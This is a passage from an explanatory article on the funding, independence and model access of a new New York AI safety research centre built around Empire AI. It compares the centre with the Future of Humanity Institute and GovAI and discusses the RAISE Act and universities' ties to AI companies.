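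They will use Empire AI, a computing project that Hochul's office values at $500 million. That figure is for the computers, not the centre's own budget. At least $275 million of it is public money, according to *Hochul launches Empire AI initiative to drive groundbreaking research in New York* (2024): a $250 million capital grant from the state and $25 million over ten years through SUNY.

Private donors also support Empire AI. The Simons Foundation paid for the processors in Empire AI's first machine, according to Empire AI's *Who We Are*, and the foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) offers money for research that uses the system. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, is a donor and chairs Empire AI's board. These donors are at least different from those who dominate the older centres.

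| | Future of Humanity Institute | GovAI | New York centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Big questions about humanity's future | Policy research, advice and training | Testing AI systems, research and training |
| Main source of money | A university school, then one large donor | A few philanthropic funders | Public and private money for computing |
| Who employs the researchers? | Oxford | GovAI | Their own universities |
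| Who could stop the work? | The university | Its donors | The state, or companies that refuse access |

The New York centre's independence will probably depend on its access to models. Its researchers can download open models and run them on Empire AI without asking anyone, but they can study a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra only if OpenAI gives them access. New York has a law on advanced AI, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and on the day of the launch the state opened a website where large developers can register under it. The act's transparency and reporting duties should help officials notice dangerous new abilities. But a company can file a report without letting anyone test its model, and if testers need its permission, it can set conditions on what they see and publish.

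Universities are not neutral about these companies either. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that universities in a coalition called the AI Alliance joined the push against the RAISE Act, an early version of which would have barred developers from releasing some dangerous models. Some universities also have direct links to the companies. Anthropic gave 50,000 people at Northeastern University access to Claude, and OpenAI paid for a journalism ethics programme at New York University. Tenured researchers can ignore such deals more easily than university presidents can.

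Public money also brings political pressure. Hochul presented the centre as proof that New York was acting while the federal government was not. A later governor could lose interest, or prefer results that do not frighten away employers. A fixed multi-year budget and a right to publish without the governor's approval would help, much as a ten-year grant did in Cambridge.

The New York centre is also a poor substitute for the older ones in one respect, because it will mostly test systems that already exist. Governments rarely pay for research on a technology that may be decades away, and in 2005 Bostrom's institute had no track record or clear discipline to show an ordinary academic funder. Someone like James Martin could take that risk. Now that advanced AI is a practical problem for governments, they have much less excuse for leaving a few philanthropists to fund this research.
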